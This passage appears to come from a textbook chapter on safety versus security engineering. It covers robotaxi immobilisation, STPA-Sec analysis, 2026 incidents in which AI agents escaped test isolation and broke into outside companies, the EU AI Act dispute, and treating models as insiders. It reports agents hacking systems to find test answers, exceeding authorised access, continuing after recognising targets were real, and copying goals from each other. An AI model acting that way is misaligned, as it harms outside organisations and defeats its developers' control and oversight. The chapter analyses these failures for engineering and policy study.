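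Driverless cars have a similar conflict, because attackers can exploit their safe fallback, which is to stop. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, as its designers intended, and stayed there until someone removed the cone. Anyone could block an ambulance's route in the same way, without hacking anything. Cars that were less ready to stop would be harder to immobilise but more dangerous to people in their way. It would be better for the car to creep to the kerb where it can, or for remote staff to move it, though the operator would then have to make sure that nobody could impersonate the staff.

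Passwords can also be dangerous. An implanted defibrillator that accepts commands only with the right password is hard to attack, but a doctor treating the patient in an emergency abroad may not have the password.

### One analysis for accidents and attacks

Engineers are more likely to notice such conflicts early if they analyse accidents and attacks together. In 2013 William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a method for this, *STPA-Sec*, which extends Leveson's own method of hazard analysis to security. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent, not from a list of possible attackers. For the hospital shuttle described earlier, the analysis could go like this:

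1. The analysts list the losses, such as an injured visitor or a delayed ambulance.
2. They identify the states that could lead to these losses. The shuttle might be moving with a person too close in front, or standing in the ambulance lane.
3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the shuttle. A camera informs the computer, the computer operates the brakes, and a remote operator can order a stop.
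4. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
5. They look for accidental and deliberate causes, and write rules to prevent the dangerous states.

| Problem with the command to stop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when someone steps out | Mud on the lens | Tape on the lens |
| Unnecessary, in the ambulance lane | A shadow that looks like a person | A cardboard figure |
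| Too late | A busy network delays the operator's order | An attacker floods the network |
| Ends too soon | The camera loses sight of the person | An attacker forges an "all clear" message |

One rule might be that the shuttle must not move when something blocks the camera. This covers both mud and tape, so the analysts do not need to estimate how likely sabotage is. Another might be that the shuttle must leave the ambulance lane before it parks. But someone could then strand the shuttle in that lane by taping over its camera. Because the analysts have found the conflict between these rules before anyone has built the shuttle, they can add a second sensor or make the shuttle light enough to push.

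The method gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that the shuttle meets its target of one collision per million trips. It also covers only the losses listed in the first step. If nobody lists the theft of camera footage, the analysis will not cover how to prevent it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

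Hugging Face did not know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure described an intrusion by an unknown attacker's AI agents, which had gained access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face said it had informed law enforcement and had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The team had to run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

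Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its August report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and named reward hacking as a main cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but kept hacking because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check their method. The extra hacking did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorised, but continued.

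Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left them with access. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

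The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That view is reasonable where the model believed its instructions. It is less convincing for the four Opus 4.7 runs, because in all of them the model came to recognise that the system was real and never stopped for that reason.

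According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

### Applying the definitions

The break-ins are hard to classify under the rival definitions of safety and security. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes a cyberattack to an AI malfunction, and so describes a security problem with a safety cause.

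| Definition | Developer's view | Victim's view |
|---|---|---|
| By intent | Safety failure | Security failure only if an AI agent can be an adversary |
| By what is at risk | Safety failure | Security failure |
| By resulting state (1998) | Safety failure if data count as property | The same |

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to harm an outside organisation, so on this view both companies had a safety failure. But the agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them on purpose, insofar as software can have a purpose. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders as adversaries. If an AI agent does not belong on that list, the break-in at Hugging Face was not a security failure, which seems implausible.

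If we distinguish safety from security by what is at risk, we don't have to decide whether software has intentions. OpenAI's system harmed an outside organisation, which is a safety failure, and an intruder got into Hugging Face's system, which is a security failure. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, so OpenAI had a security failure too. However, this is a loose reading of Qi and colleagues, who describe security as protection from *malicious* actors.

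Under the 1998 definition, the cause is irrelevant. None of the companies reported any danger to life, health or the environment, so the incident was a safety failure only if it endangered property. If data are property, as the draft European standard suggests, an agent that controls a company's servers endangers that property even if it deletes nothing. If property means only physical things, the year's most prominent AI incident was not a safety failure. Under either reading, it would have been one if the same agents had been in a hospital's network, where they could have endangered patients.

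The definition's "defined conditions" fit these cases better than its list of harms does. Both companies switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests, which was acceptable only if the agents were isolated. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, and Anthropic's had never been isolated. This supports Koopman and Widen's objection that a condition is worth little unless something enforces it.

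For engineers, the classification matters less than the kind of failure they have to plan for. An agent stuck on an impossible task does not fail at random. It may keep trying until it finds the one flaw in its enclosure, as an attacker would. Developers therefore have to plan for the worst case even without a human adversary, and even though six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, would be a good record for random faults. OpenAI's response combines stricter alignment requirements during training with tighter isolation and access controls.

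### The dispute over the AI Act

European officials and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to companies whose models are already on the market. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the rules may leave out the most dangerous ones. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

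The European Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with training. Soares also reports that, according to officials in Brussels, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. This suggests the Commission believes the reporting duty can apply to tests. The Commission also said in a press release that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. This supports its position more for models headed for release than for a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Euronews (2026) reported in July that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch.

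Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, takes a position in between. It calls the matter an open question, but argues that the Act applies to models a company uses internally unless their sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so it does not cover an accidental escape in which agents broke into real companies. The exemption would be harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it distinguishes from its "pre-release" model, also took part.

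Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, attributes the difficulty to the Act being product legislation, whose duties depend on when a product reaches the market. He sees a similar problem in liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Regulators would then have to decide whether that defence is enough or examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

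The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for advanced models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Küsters's point about the reporting duty does not apply to that theory, but the Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for testing.

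### Treating models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), recommends that organisations treat AI models as they treat employees with access to important systems. This approach does not depend on how the incidents are classified. An employee need not be malicious to be a risk, because anyone can make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies already manage this risk by checking identities, limiting what each person can access and recording what they do.

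Nadella wants the controls to sit outside the model, where it cannot switch them off. Every significant action should leave a record that the model cannot alter, no model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He also wants developers to let users see a model's written reasoning, but warns that this reasoning may not accurately reflect what the model is doing.

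Küsters describes another problem with relying on written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company first learned of the July break-in from unusual activity on its network. When dangerous plans are rare among millions of runs, even an accurate monitoring program produces mostly false alarms, like the psychosis detector described earlier.

The comparison with insiders suits these incidents well, because the agents started with legitimate access and went beyond it. But it has limits. Unlike an agent, an employee may be deterred from breaking the rules by fear of dismissal or prison. Banks also require two people to approve a large payment, because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. Copies of one model lack that independence, and OpenAI found that its agents adopted goals from one another. Nadella proposes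 using different models, but the study by Elliot Kim and colleagues showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

External controls can fail too. OpenAI isolated the agents with controls outside the model, as Nadella recommends, but the agents got through by finding previously unknown flaws.
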